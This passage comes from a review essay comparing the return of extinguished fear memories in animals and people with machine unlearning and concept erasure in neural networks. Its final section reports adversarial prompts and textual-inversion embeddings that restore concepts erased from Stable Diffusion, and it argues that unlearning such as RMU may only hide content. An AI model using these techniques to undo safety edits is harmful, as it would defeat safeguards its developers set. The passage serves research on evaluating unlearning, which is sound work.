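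The evidence from drug studies in people is also mixed. In one small trial, people with a spider phobia expected to pick up a tarantula, but the experimenters stopped them just before they did. Propranolol, a beta-blocker, then reduced their fear. Vaverková and colleagues also cite case studies in which propranolol helped patients with post-traumatic stress disorder only when the session had violated their expectations. Laboratory experiments have not confirmed this pattern. In *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, propranolol after a reminder did not weaken a learned fear, whichever context the reminder came in. *Better, worse, or different than expected* tested prediction error directly, with about 60 people in three groups. Propranolol reduced fear no more after a surprising reminder than after an unsurprising one.

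### Extinction shortly after a reminder

Drugs such as anisomycin are too toxic to give to patients, so a purely behavioural treatment would be much more useful. Monfils and colleagues proposed one in 2009. If a reminder makes a memory unstable, extinction during that period might rewrite the memory instead of adding a competing one. They played rats a feared tone once, without a shock, and began extinction within a few hours. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* describes a wait of 10 or 60 minutes in the main version. The rats' fear did not return after a month, after unsignalled shocks or in a new chamber. It did return in rats whose extinction began after the memory should have become stable again.

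The procedure hardly differs from ordinary extinction, which also begins by presenting the cue without a shock. Chalkia and colleagues point out that the reminder amounts to a ten-minute pause between the first and second trials of extinction. Any explanation has to account for why the pause matters so much.

Ponnusamy and colleagues' comparison of extinction procedures, described above, gave evidence for both sides. Only the rats reminded before extinction lost their fear after a delay, as one expects from interference with storage. But a reminder after extinction also prevented the fear from returning, so the order of the sessions seems to affect how the fear declines more than whether it comes back.

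Schiller and colleagues reported in 2010 that the procedure worked in people. Their participants saw blue and yellow squares, one of which sometimes came with a mild shock to the wrist. The next day, some participants saw that square once, waited ten minutes and then went through extinction. On the third day their skin conductance showed no return of fear. Fear did return in participants who had waited six hours after the reminder, and in those who had received no reminder. When Schiller's team retested some participants a year later, those who had waited ten minutes still seemed protected. The result attracted great interest because exposure therapy for anxiety relies on extinction, and patients often relapse.

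Chalkia and colleagues tried to repeat the central comparison as exactly as possible. They registered their plan in advance and tested 62 people in each group, which gave them a 90% chance of detecting the average effect found in earlier human experiments. Fear returned in both groups. The difference between responses to the feared and safe squares, scaled to each person's response to the shock itself, grew by 0.21 in people who had the reminder and by 0.16 in people who did not. The gap between the groups was not statistically significant, and its direction was the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted. After four unsignalled shocks, fear rose again by nearly the same amount in both groups (0.22 and 0.21).

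The replication took longer than planned because the published rules for excluding participants were wrong. When Chalkia and colleagues applied them, they had to exclude far more people than Schiller's team had reported excluding. Schiller's team then supplied corrected rules and later published an addendum, which said that they had actually decided whom to exclude by looking over each person's data. Even the rules in the addendum did not fully match those decisions, since three people in the original sample failed them and nine people whom the team had excluded passed.

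The replication team also obtained the original data and reported seven sets of analyses in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (2020). Using the same case-by-case exclusions, the team could reproduce most of the published results for the first experiment. Under every consistent exclusion rule it tried, fear returned to a similar degree with and without the reminder, so the reminder's apparent benefit depended on which participants were excluded. For Schiller's second experiment, data on excluded participants were not available, and a reanalysis of the remaining participants did not confirm the published difference.

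That second experiment used two feared cues in each person and gave a reminder of only one before extinction. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance* repeated this design with more than 60 people and added pupil size as another measure of fear. Unsignalled shocks brought back fear of both cues about equally. The original report had tested each cue separately and never compared the two directly. Separate tests can give one significant and one non-significant result even when responses to the two cues hardly differ.

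Other results vary. *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* reported success with unpleasant sounds in place of shocks. *Are fear memories erasable?* reported two failures with pictures of spiders, which are closer than coloured squares to what people with phobias fear. Supporters of the procedure can attribute such failures to differences in the cues, shocks or measurements, but this explanation is much less convincing when a close replication fails. If the exact conditions of the original experiment don't produce the effect, there is little reason to search for conditions that prevent it.

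A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto, which Chalkia and colleagues summarise, found a small-to-moderate benefit in people, no significant benefit for fear in animals, and a large benefit for memories of reward in animals. Smaller samples tended to show larger effects, which is often a sign that unsuccessful small experiments went unpublished, but a statistical check for this bias indicated that no correction was needed. The meta-analysis predates the large replication. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, from July 2026, finds that only a minority of later experiments have reproduced Schiller's result.

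Extinction after a reminder therefore does not reliably prevent fear from returning in people, and in rats it works in some laboratories but not in others. These results remove what had looked like the most practical evidence that a human fear memory can be rewritten, but they do not refute reconsolidation, because the drug experiments never depended on this procedure.

### Lost from storage or out of reach

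Even when a treatment does cause amnesia, some researchers think it has damaged the stored memory, while others think the memory may survive in a form that the usual cues can't retrieve. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* (Fernández, Bavassi and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual way to tell these apart. A loss of storage should be irreversible, but a failure of retrieval may be reversed by time or by a procedure that helps recovery.

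Some of the evidence favours failed retrieval over erasure. Lattal and Abel reported in 2004 that mice given anisomycin after recalling a feared chamber lost their fear but later regained it. The drug can't have erased a memory that comes back without retraining. Lasting amnesia is as ambiguous as extinction without recovery, because the memory could be either erased or still stored but inaccessible.

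Fernández and colleagues tried to get around this with an indirect test in people. Participants learned pairs of nonsense syllables. The next day they learned a list of invented words, and one group was reminded of the syllables five minutes beforehand. On day three, both groups made more mistakes on the syllables than people who had not learned the invented words. These scores could not show whether the two groups made mistakes for the same reason.

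Recalling one memory can temporarily block related ones, so an intact memory of the syllables should make the invented words on the second list harder to recall. This happened in the group without a reminder but not in the group with one. Fernández and colleagues conclude that only the reminded group's memory of the syllables was damaged. However, each group had only 13 people, and the conclusion assumes that a memory that doesn't interfere with others must be damaged. A memory that was merely harder to activate might also fail to interfere.

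### Recalling a memory with light after amnesia

A more direct approach is to bypass the cue and activate the cells that took part in the learning, as Li and colleagues did after extinction. *United states of amnesia* traces the idea to Richard Semon, who proposed in 1904 that experience leaves a lasting change in specific neurons, called the engram, and that reactivating them brings back the memory. In 2015 Ryan, Roy, Pignatelli and colleagues at MIT used this approach on amnesic mice. Knight writes in *Researchers find lost memories* that neuroscientists had debated the question fiercely for years.

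The mice had been altered so that cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, would make a light-sensitive protein if they were active during learning. A drug in the food kept this labelling off until shortly before training. The mice then received shocks in a chamber and, immediately afterwards, an injection of either anisomycin or salt water. The next day, the anisomycin mice froze much less in that chamber than the others.

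The next day, all the mice spent 12 minutes in a different chamber while blue light to the labelled cells went on and off every three minutes. Both groups froze to about the same degree when the light was on, and neither froze when it was off. But the amnesia remained, and when the anisomycin mice went back to the original chamber a day later, they again froze less than the others.

The light itself did not frighten the mice, since it caused no freezing in mice whose cells were labelled during a visit without shocks. It also did not bring back a memory in mice whose learning the experimenters had disrupted by silencing a later part of the hippocampal circuit during training. Ryan and colleagues obtained the same recovery with a different protein-synthesis blocker, with labelled cells in the amygdala, and with a test in which the mice avoided the place where the light came on.

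Most of these experiments blocked the first storage of the memory, but one tested reconsolidation. Two days after training, the mice went back to the feared chamber and then received anisomycin. They froze less in the chamber the next day, as the reconsolidation hypothesis predicts. A day after that, shining light on the labelled cells made the mice freeze.

Someone who saw only these mice's behaviour in the chamber would have concluded that the fear memory was gone, and repeating the test would have confirmed it. Tests for renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery all end by presenting a cue for the animal to sense. If the damage lies between the cue and the memory, an animal could show no fear on any of them while the memory is still stored. Ryan and colleagues did not run all of these tests on their mice, so another cue might have revealed the fear. But their result shows that behaviour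 alone is not enough to prove deletion in any learning system.

The anisomycin dose in this experiment caused amnesia, but the cells could still make the light-sensitive protein, so it did not stop all protein synthesis. The amnesia was also incomplete, since the feared chamber still reactivated more of the original cells than chance would predict. A stronger treatment might have destroyed more. Freezing shows that fear came back, but not how much else did.

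Ryan and colleagues addressed the last point with mice that had explored a harmless chamber and then received anisomycin. They switched on the cells labelled in that chamber while giving the mice shocks somewhere else. The mice later froze in the first chamber, where they had never been shocked, but not in a different one. The labelled cells must have kept some information about the first chamber.

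Other kinds of forgetting respond to the same treatment. Mice normally forget a frightening chamber encountered in infancy. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* labelled cells in 17-day-old mice during conditioning, and light on those cells made the mice freeze when they were 63 days old. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, from June 2026, found a more lasting recovery. Sleep-deprived mice treated a mouse they had already met as a stranger. Two days after their labelled cells were stimulated, they treated it as familiar without any light, so ordinary cues could retrieve the memory again.

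In Ryan and colleagues' untreated mice, the labelled cells had stronger synapses than their neighbours and more of the small spines on which synapses form. Both differences were missing in the mice given anisomycin, but labelled cells in the dentate gyrus still connected preferentially to labelled cells in the next region of the hippocampus. Ryan and colleagues suggest that this pattern of connections holds the information and that the stronger synapses let ordinary cues reach it. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2018), in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, call a memory in this condition a silent engram. Someone who defines memory as strengthened synapses could still say that the drug erased it, but would have to accept that an erased memory can produce as much fear as an intact one.

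A memory can also survive physical changes that look like erasure. An and colleagues found that repeated extinction returned synapses in the amygdala to roughly their untrained strength, but Ryan and colleagues' work with amnesic mice shows that a memory can survive that kind of loss. A weak signal on a brain scan may be similarly misleading. *Disruption of Memory Reconsolidation Erases a Fear Memory Trace* followed 19 people for 18 months after extinction that began either ten minutes or six hours after a reminder. Activity in the amygdala on the third day predicted how much fear returned, and the paper's title describes a weak signal there as erasure. In Ryan's amnesic mice, the feared chamber also produced less activity in the amygdala than in mice with normal memory, but the difference disappeared when light activated the labelled cells in the hippocampus.

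## What learning theory predicts when a response is trained away

The amnesic mice showed that a memory can survive with no visible effect on behaviour. Biologists have to infer this from cells they can only partly observe. In a mathematical model of learning, every stored number is visible, so we can calculate how much of an association survives when training removes the response. That amount depends on what else the learner can change to correct its mistakes.

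The usual starting point is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Suppose a light predicts food. After each trial, the rule changes V, the strength of the association between light and food, by

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

Here λ is 1 if food arrives and 0 if it doesn't. V also serves as the animal's expectation of food, so the bracket is the prediction error. The size of α depends on how noticeable the light is, and the size of β depends on the food. Together they set the speed of learning.

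Engineers know the same formula as the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960 to train simple networks. It changes each weight by the learning rate times the input times the difference between target and output. If the input is 1 when the light is on and the weight is V, the two formulas are identical. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) recounts that Sutton and Barto pointed this out in 1981. For a one-layer network, the delta rule amounts to gradient descent on the squared error. Developers also use gradient descent to train and fine-tune deep networks, although there the effect of changing one weight depends on all the others.

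If αβ = 0.3, each trial with food closes 30% of the gap between V and 1. V goes from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.51, and reaches 0.97 after ten trials. If the light then comes on ten times without food, each trial removes 30% of what is left, and V falls to 0.03.

This learner stores everything it has learned about the light in one number, V, which is nearly back at its starting value. If food returned, V would rise almost exactly as it does in a learner that had never seen the light, so there would be no savings. Nor would the response come back in a different room. By any of the definitions of deletion given earlier, the ten unrewarded trials have deleted the association.

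### When the room shares the error

The Rescorla-Wagner rule seemed to predict that extinction erases a learned response. Animals' extinguished responses often return, so many researchers rejected the rule as an account of extinction. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) argue in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* that this was a mistake, because the rule predicts complete erasure only if it leaves out the animal's surroundings, which the original version included.

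When several cues are present, V in the bracket is the sum of their strengths, and the same error changes the strength of each. Suppose the ten trials without food take place in a new room. The room starts with a strength of 0 and has the same learning rate as the light.

| Trials without food | Light | Room | Total expectation of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.68 | −0.29 | 0.39 |
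| 2 | 0.56 | −0.41 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.52 | −0.45 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.00 |

The response disappears faster than before because two associative strengths now change to reduce the error. But the light has lost only half its strength, and the room, which has become a signal of no food, cancels the rest. Outside the room the total is 0.49, so the response returns at half its original strength. This return is called renewal, and it follows from the same equation that erased the single association.

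In this example, half of the association is gone and the other half is inhibited, so it doesn't fit either hypothesis about erasure neatly. Barad similarly concluded that extinction involves both erasure and inhibition. The proportion depends on the learning rates for the light and the room. If the rate is a for the light and b for the room, the light keeps b/(a + b) of its strength. If the room's rate were nine times the light's, 90% of the association would remain intact.

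In the toy network in *Hidden not Deleted*, changing one bias silences a feature detector. This is close to the extreme case in which all of the change happens outside the association. An animal can get away from inhibition tied to a room by leaving the room, but a bias is part of every computation the network makes. If erasure works by changing a bias, no change of prompt will remove the inhibition, and the content could stay hidden on every test that leaves the weights unchanged.

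The rule also implies that more extinction training in the same room changes nothing once the total prediction reaches zero, because there is no error left. This is hard to reconcile with An and colleagues' results, in which further extinction sessions brought the rats' synapses closer to their untrained state. To weaken the association further, the trainer has to produce a new error. Moving to a second unfamiliar room would produce one, since the light would again predict food at 0.49. Extinction there would leave the light at about 0.24, and extinction in a third room would leave it at 0.12.

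Experiments give this some support. Paskewitz and colleagues cite work in which extinction in three contexts led to less renewal in rats than extinction in one. Giving rats extra shocks during extinction, unconnected with the feared cue, also reduced renewal. According to the model, the shocks stop the room from becoming a safety signal, so correcting the error weakens the feared cue more. Presenting two feared cues together after extinguishing each separately had a similar effect. Their remaining strengths add up to a new prediction of shock, and both weaken when no shock comes. However, three cues together gave less protection than two, whereas the model predicts more.

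By analogy, erasure training on many different prompts should leave less of a concept behind than training on a single prompt. That is a reasonable guess for a deep network, but the equation doesn't prove it.

### What the example leaves out

The figure of 0.49 depends on simplifying assumptions. The example ignores the room where the animal first learned about the food, which would gain some strength of its own, and the time between trials, when the animal sees the room without the light. Paskewitz and colleagues include both in their simulations. But they set the learning rates by hand and tried to reproduce only which group of animals shows more fear, so their model is little guide to the exact amount that survives.

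Under the basic rule, associations don't change while the animal waits, so the rule can't produce spontaneous recovery. Paskewitz and colleagues add the assumption that negative associations fade with time while positive ones last. The room's −0.49 would then drift towards zero and the response would come back. Independent evidence for this assumption comes from an experiment in which a safety signal had lost some of its power to hold back fear after 35 days, while the fear itself was as strong as ever. The revised model predicts that less fear should return with time if the animal is tested outside the extinction room, because the inhibition that fades belongs to that room. Paskewitz and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

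The model explains reinstatement in a similar way. A shock given alone in the extinction room cancels the room's negative strength. This should increase fear only in that room, and in an experiment on rats, shocks did have a larger effect when given in the test room. But Li and colleagues' mice received their extra shocks in one chamber and showed more fear in another. The model can't easily explain this unless the two chambers seemed alike to the mice.

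Two other results require changes to the rule itself. In one experiment, animals underwent extinction to two cues, each in a different room. Swapping the rooms brought back some fear, even though the animals had gone through extinction in both. A model with one number for each room can't produce this, so it needs another for each combination of cue and room. The original rule also predicts that a safety signal presented alone should gradually lose its effect, but experiments show that it doesn't. Paskewitz and colleagues correct this by not letting the expected outcome fall below zero.

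### Overwriting an association inside a prompt

Language models can learn associations without any change to their weights. If a prompt defines an invented word, the model can use it correctly a few lines later. Attention layers make this possible, and different kinds of layer store the association in different ways.

Standard attention, called softmax attention, matches queries to keys as cross-attention does, and it keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. Linear attention saves memory by compressing the whole past into one grid of numbers, S. A version called DeltaNet updates this grid for each new pair of key k and value v by

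S ← S + β kᵀ(v − kS)

The product kS is the value that the memory currently predicts for that key, so DeltaNet stores only its prediction error. Qiao proves that this update is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the key as the cue and the value as the outcome. A simpler kind of linear attention adds kᵀv each time without subtracting the value it already predicts.

Qiao trained small models, with one or two layers, to remember arbitrary pairs within a prompt, then tested them on conditioning procedures that were not in their training. In one test, a cue appeared five times with one outcome and then five times with another. One-layer DeltaNet models kept 0.065 of the original association, while softmax models kept 0.676. The simpler linear models kept 0.689, so the difference comes from DeltaNet's error correction rather than compression.

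After eight extinction trials, in which the outcome was zero, the softmax models had lost 94.2% of their response and the DeltaNet models only 13.9%. Most of DeltaNet's loss was unrelated to extinction, because it lost 9.3% when unrelated pairs replaced the extinction trials. Someone who measured only the response would conclude that softmax attention had forgotten the association and that DeltaNet had kept it.

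A renewal test led to the opposite conclusion about softmax attention. The models learned an association alongside one context marker, went through extinction alongside another, and then saw the cue with the original marker again. In softmax models, the response returned by 38.8% with one layer and 43.8% with two, beyond the sum of the separate effects of cue and context. The original tokens had remained in the layer's memory. Of the 21 models with error-correcting memory, 18 showed no renewal beyond that sum.

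Qiao's result does not show that the error-correcting models erased the association. In the example of the light and the room, renewal comes entirely from adding the two strengths, and Qiao's measure subtracts exactly this additive effect. The result rules out a second, context-dependent record of the kind that softmax attention keeps, but part of the first association could remain, inhibited by the context.

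Qiao's test for spontaneous recovery also shows that apparent recovery can be an artefact. After a delay filled with unrelated pairs, two-layer DeltaNet models seemed to regain 8.11% of an extinguished response. But the models also responded slightly to cues they had never seen, and some tests fell at positions in the prompt beyond those used in training. With both problems corrected, the largest average recovery was 0.29%. A returning response is evidence of a surviving memory only if it exceeds the model's response to something it never learned.

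These tests concern associations that a model forms while reading a prompt, and Qiao explicitly excludes the slow training of its weights. A softmax layer can return to the original tokens because the prompt still contains them, but a trained image model doesn't keep a list of its Van Gogh pictures. The tests therefore can't show whether concept erasure deletes anything. They do show that, in an artificial system, a response can fall almost to zero while the whole record of the original learning remains in memory.

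### Old facts that vanish and come back

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found something similar in trained weights. They studied accidental forgetting, in which a model loses old facts while it learns new ones. They trained a small language model on biographies of 4,000 invented people in two groups, A and B. For each attribute, such as birthplace or employer, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's came from the other. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half, without showing it any of the old biographies again.

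Recall of group A's facts fell to 53% within 30 steps. It then rose to 93%, although the model was still training only on the new people, and later declined to 75%. Recall of group B's facts barely fell during the collapse. In an attention-only version of the model, recall of group A's facts fell further, to 12%. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly, without a collapse.

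At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 97% of group A's facts. But it had become biased towards B's half as a whole, so it often ranked a wrong answer from that half first overall.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a much smaller network, in which each fact has a key (the question) and a value (the answer). All keys have a part in common, because the questions take similar forms, and a part of their own. When training corrects the model's error on a new fact, it changes the hidden state, the network's internal representation, for every key that resembles the new one. If any two keys overlap by an amount a, each old hidden state moves by roughly

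−a × (average error on the new facts)

The errors specific to individual facts largely cancel in the average, leaving the one thing the new facts have in common, that their answers lie in B's half. All the old hidden states therefore move in the same direction, towards that half, and keep nearly the same positions relative to one another. The facts are still distinguishable, but the shift biases the output layer's predictions for all of them.

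Recovery depends on normalization, a standard step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a larger shared shift leaves less room for the part that identifies the individual fact. Write s for the size of the shift and σ for the size of the individual part. In a simplified version of the model, the shift grows when

σ·m(shared) − s·m(individual)

is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Each m measures how strongly that part of the hidden state favours the correct answers to the new questions over the model's current predictions.

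At first, the individual parts for the new people point confidently to wrong answers, so m(individual) is negative. Shrinking these parts reduces the error, and the shift grows. Once the model has learned each new person, the individual parts point to the right answers and m(individual) becomes positive. The shift now interferes with those answers, so training reduces it. Because the old and new facts share the shift, it shrinks for both. In the small network without normalization, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

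Training also moves each old fact in its own direction, towards the answers of new facts with similar keys. These changes are small at first, but nothing reverses them, and they cause the slow decline at the end. Removing the shared shift barely reduces this part of the forgetting, which is the closest to deletion of anything in the experiment.

The strongest evidence for the explanation comes from an intervention on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model trained on ordinary text. The model answered 87% of 422 test facts correctly before the new training, and 28% after 80 steps of training on invented people. Palit and colleagues then removed the largest single component of the total change in each of 112 weight matrices, meaning the pattern that accounts for more of that change than any other. Recall rose to 77%. Removing a random component of the same size left recall at 28%.

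After 400 steps, the edit had raised recall of the old facts from 38% to 70%, while recall of the new ones had fallen from 90% to 40%. Despite this considerable loss, the edit did more than undo the training, because the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at any point in training when its recall of the new facts was equally good.

Continued training didn't always bring the old facts back. When the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old ones kept falling, from 87% to 55% after 400 steps. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful and training never removes it. Removing the largest component still raised recall to 79%, so the failure to recover during training didn't mean that these facts were lost.

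Deliberate unlearning might work in a similar way. RMU pushes the whole forget set towards one fixed direction, and refusal training gives many different questions the same kind of answer. If such a method mainly adds a common shift, then removing a small part of the weight change should restore much of the content. This is a prediction, since Palit and colleagues did not test deliberate unlearning. An unlearning method could also make many changes specific to each item, which would be harder to reverse.

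### Why relearning some items can restore others

Palit and colleagues also mixed a few old facts into the new training. In their small network, rehearsing 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%. Rehearsal counteracted the shift that all the facts shared.

A similar effect can occur without any common shift. The simplest case is a network with one layer and one output, which multiplies each input by a list of weights w and adds up the results. Suppose it has learned two sets of items perfectly, with weights w₀. The rows of a matrix X₁ hold the inputs in set 1. A random disturbance v, with no preferred direction, then changes the weights to w₀ + v. The outputs for set 1 are now wrong by X₁v, and the expected squared error is proportional to

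tr(X₁X₁ᵀ)

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Here it gives the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs.

Now the network relearns set 2 and sees nothing of set 1. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the inputs in set 2, so training can remove only the part of v that lies along those inputs. Let P₂ be the matrix that picks out this part. When the network has relearned set 2 perfectly, (I − P₂)v is left of the disturbance, where I is the identity matrix. The expected error on set 1 is then proportional to

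tr(X₁(I − P₂)X₁ᵀ)

This equals the earlier error minus tr(X₁P₂X₁ᵀ), which is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts of set 1's inputs that lie along set 2's. A sum of squares can't be negative, so on average relearning set 2 never increases the error on set 1. The average error stays the same only if the two sets of inputs are at right angles.

If each set has one item, both inputs have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.5, then the overlapping part has length 0.5. Its square is 0.25, so the expected error on the first item falls by a quarter. The network improves on an item it did not practise, even though the right answers to the two items may be unrelated.

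In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a network with a hidden layer 100 random associations, damaged these by teaching it five new ones, and then retrained it on part of the original set. Early in retraining, the associations left out improved nearly as much as those included, even when only 10 of the 100 were included. Each association depended on many weights, and retraining pushed all the weights back towards their old values.

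Training on unrelated material can also restore some of a damaged memory. In *Unicycling Helps Your French* (1995), Harvey and Stone damaged a network's memory of one task and then trained it on an unrelated one. In a space with many dimensions, a step from a randomly disturbed point towards almost any distant target also brings the weights slightly closer to where they were before the disturbance. When the damage was random, 65.3% of 380 runs improved on the old task after one pass through the new material, and more than half were still better after 50. When the damage came from learning another task, 63.4% improved at first, but the proportion fell below half after the fifth pass. Atkins and Murre (1998) studied this kind of recovery further.

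*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) named the effect. People sometimes show it too. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes an experiment in which participants learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard and later forgot some of them. Relearning some positions helped them remember the rest. Other experiments have not found this benefit, and reminding people of part of a list can make the rest harder to recall.

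The derivation assumes random damage, and a different kind of damage can reverse the result. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) models forgetting as shrinking all the weights towards zero by the same proportion. The outputs for set 1 are then too small but still in the right ratio to one another. Relearning set 2 restores only some of the weights, which spoils that ratio. Stone and Jupp prove that set 1 gets worse on average if its inputs and answers are random. Yet the shrunken network has lost no information, since multiplying every weight by the same number would restore both sets perfectly. Items that fail to return when others are relearned therefore aren't necessarily gone.

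Unlearning also differs from random damage because methods such as gradient ascent change the model in a direction that raises the error on the forget set. In the two-item example, suppose unlearning lowers both outputs by 1. Relearning the second item then corrects half of the mistake on the first, and the first item's squared error falls from 1 to 0.25. If unlearning had instead lowered the first output by 1 and raised the second by 1, relearning the second would increase the first item's squared error from 1 to 2.25. A method that pushes all the forgotten answers the same way should therefore be easier to reverse with a few examples than the random case suggests.

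The effect also depends on the size of the network. With random inputs that average zero, relearning 50 items halves the expected error on other items in a network with 100 weights, but makes almost no difference in one with a million, because random inputs in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Hinton and Plaut note that inputs with only positive values keep overlapping however large the network is. Different texts also share many features, as do different images, so real models are unlikely to behave like the case with no overlap.

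That similarity makes the results harder to interpret. If the forgotten items are random, a network that never learned them can't get them right by studying a different random set, so their return is good evidence that they survived. But facts about virology, or paintings by one artist, aren't random, and a model might work out some of them from the others. For these, we still need to compare the results with those of a model that never learned them.

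### Matching tests on animals with tests on models

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) explicitly compares artificial forgetting to biological forgetting. Its method, "blur + reinforce", adjusts a model until the model's outputs reveal as little as possible about whether an input came from the data to keep or from a mixture that includes the data to forget. A second part of the training objective preserves the model's performance. Xu and Strohmer compare the blurring to extinction after a reminder, and to experiments in which people repeatedly stop themselves from recalling a word or follow an instruction to forget a list.

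The parallel is weaker than Xu and Strohmer suggest. They cite extinction after a reminder as empirical support, but the large replication by Chalkia and colleagues found no benefit in people. Xu and Strohmer themselves describe the other two procedures as making memories less accessible, which is suppression. Their test for successful unlearning also covers only a model's outputs, so a model could pass it and still store the data.

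The table below pairs each biological test with its nearest equivalent for a model. A dash means none of the papers in the last column makes the comparison.

| Test on animals or people | Nearest test on a model | Main mismatch | Comparison in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Test again after unrelated text or unrelated training | Frozen weights do not change with time | Qiao, for text in a prompt; Harvey and Stone, for training |
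| Renewal | Ask for the content in a different prompt | The new prompt may contain clues to the answer | Qiao, within a prompt |
| Reinstatement | Train on related content that omits the erased items | The training changes the weights | — |
| Rapid reacquisition | Retrain on the erased content and measure the savings | Retraining can teach the content afresh | Qiao, within a prompt; Palit and colleagues, for networks in general |
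| Relearning part of a list | Retrain on some erased items and test the others | The model may infer the others | Stone and Jupp |
| Extinction after a reminder | Blur the forget data and reinforce the rest | Using a weight does not make it unstable | Xu and Strohmer |
| Switching on memory cells with light | Set internal activations directly | Researchers can reach every unit in a model | — |

The most obvious mismatch between rats and models is that a saved model does not change with time. A rat's brain keeps changing between extinction and a test three weeks later, and Paskewitz and colleagues attribute the return of fear to inhibition fading during that period. A model's nearest equivalent to spontaneous recovery is the return of old facts during training on new ones, which Palit and colleagues describe, and that requires someone to keep changing the weights.

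Other differences make the evidence from models easier to interpret. Each test on an animal can alter the memory the next test is meant to measure. In Haubrich and colleagues' work, for example, the animals' brief visits to the chamber apparently strengthened extinction. Researchers can run each test on a fresh copy of a model. They can also give a retrained reference model the same relearning examples, a comparison that Haubrich and colleagues' experiment on rapid reacquisition lacked.

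## Tests that change the prompt or context and leave the weights alone

Renewal is good evidence that an extinguished fear has survived, because a rat can't learn anything about the shock from an unfamiliar chamber. Researchers can run a similar test on a generative model by changing its input and leaving its weights alone. The results are harder to interpret, because the input can contain information about the erased concept. If a model is given most of a picture of a church and completes it, it may have relied on the picture rather than on anything stored in its weights.

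### Steering away from a concept or making it unlikely

Lu and colleagues propose two models of what erasure does. In guidance-based avoidance, the word "church" no longer steers the network towards a picture of a church, but the network could still generate one if something else steered it there. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the network towards a church, but the edit has made pictures of churches so unlikely that the network produces something similar instead, such as another kind of building.

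The two models make different predictions. If a method works by avoidance, a better input should bring the concept back, and the edit should do little harm to other concepts. If it works by destruction, no input should bring the concept back, but the edit should also damage similar concepts. Prompts for "church" should produce a wide variety of pictures after avoidance, but much the same replacement each time after destruction.

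Avoidance is a form of suppression. Destruction in this sense is not necessarily deletion, because an edit can make a picture very unlikely without removing what the network needs to draw it. In Palit and colleagues' experiment with language models, for example, a shared shift made many old answers unlikely, but the facts stayed distinguishable.

### Probing seven erasure methods

Lu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, gradient ascent, task vectors, RECE and STEREO. RECE edits the model repeatedly, each time removing embeddings that still produce the concept. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back, then fine-tunes the model against them. They targeted ten objects, including a church, a garbage truck and a French horn, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

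An image classifier then judged whether each picture showed the erased concept. It found the right object in 78% of the unedited model's pictures, so 78% is roughly the ceiling. Lu and colleagues state in an appendix that the classifier's averages leave out the art styles, which they assessed with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. The percentages below are therefore better evidence about objects, such as garbage trucks, than about art styles, such as Van Gogh's. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised concepts that the edit should have left alone.

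| Method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Added noise | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
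| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The learned embeddings come from textual inversion, which starts from example pictures of the concept, 100 in this case. It adds random noise n to a picture to get x, then adjusts an input embedding e to minimise the average of

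‖n − ε(x,e)‖²

where ε is the noise the edited model predicts. This is the objective that originally trained the model, except that now only e changes. After 3,000 steps, the new embedding takes the place of the concept's name in the prompt. For UCE, this brought the erased objects back almost as often as the unedited model draws them from their names. For gradient ascent, it made no difference.

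The adversarial-prompt test also optimises the input, but by searching for changes to a text prompt. It brought back less than textual inversion for most methods, but more for gradient ascent and task vectors. RECE looked robust on this test (7.2%) but weak under textual inversion (58.2%), so an evaluation that used only one of the two could easily mislead.

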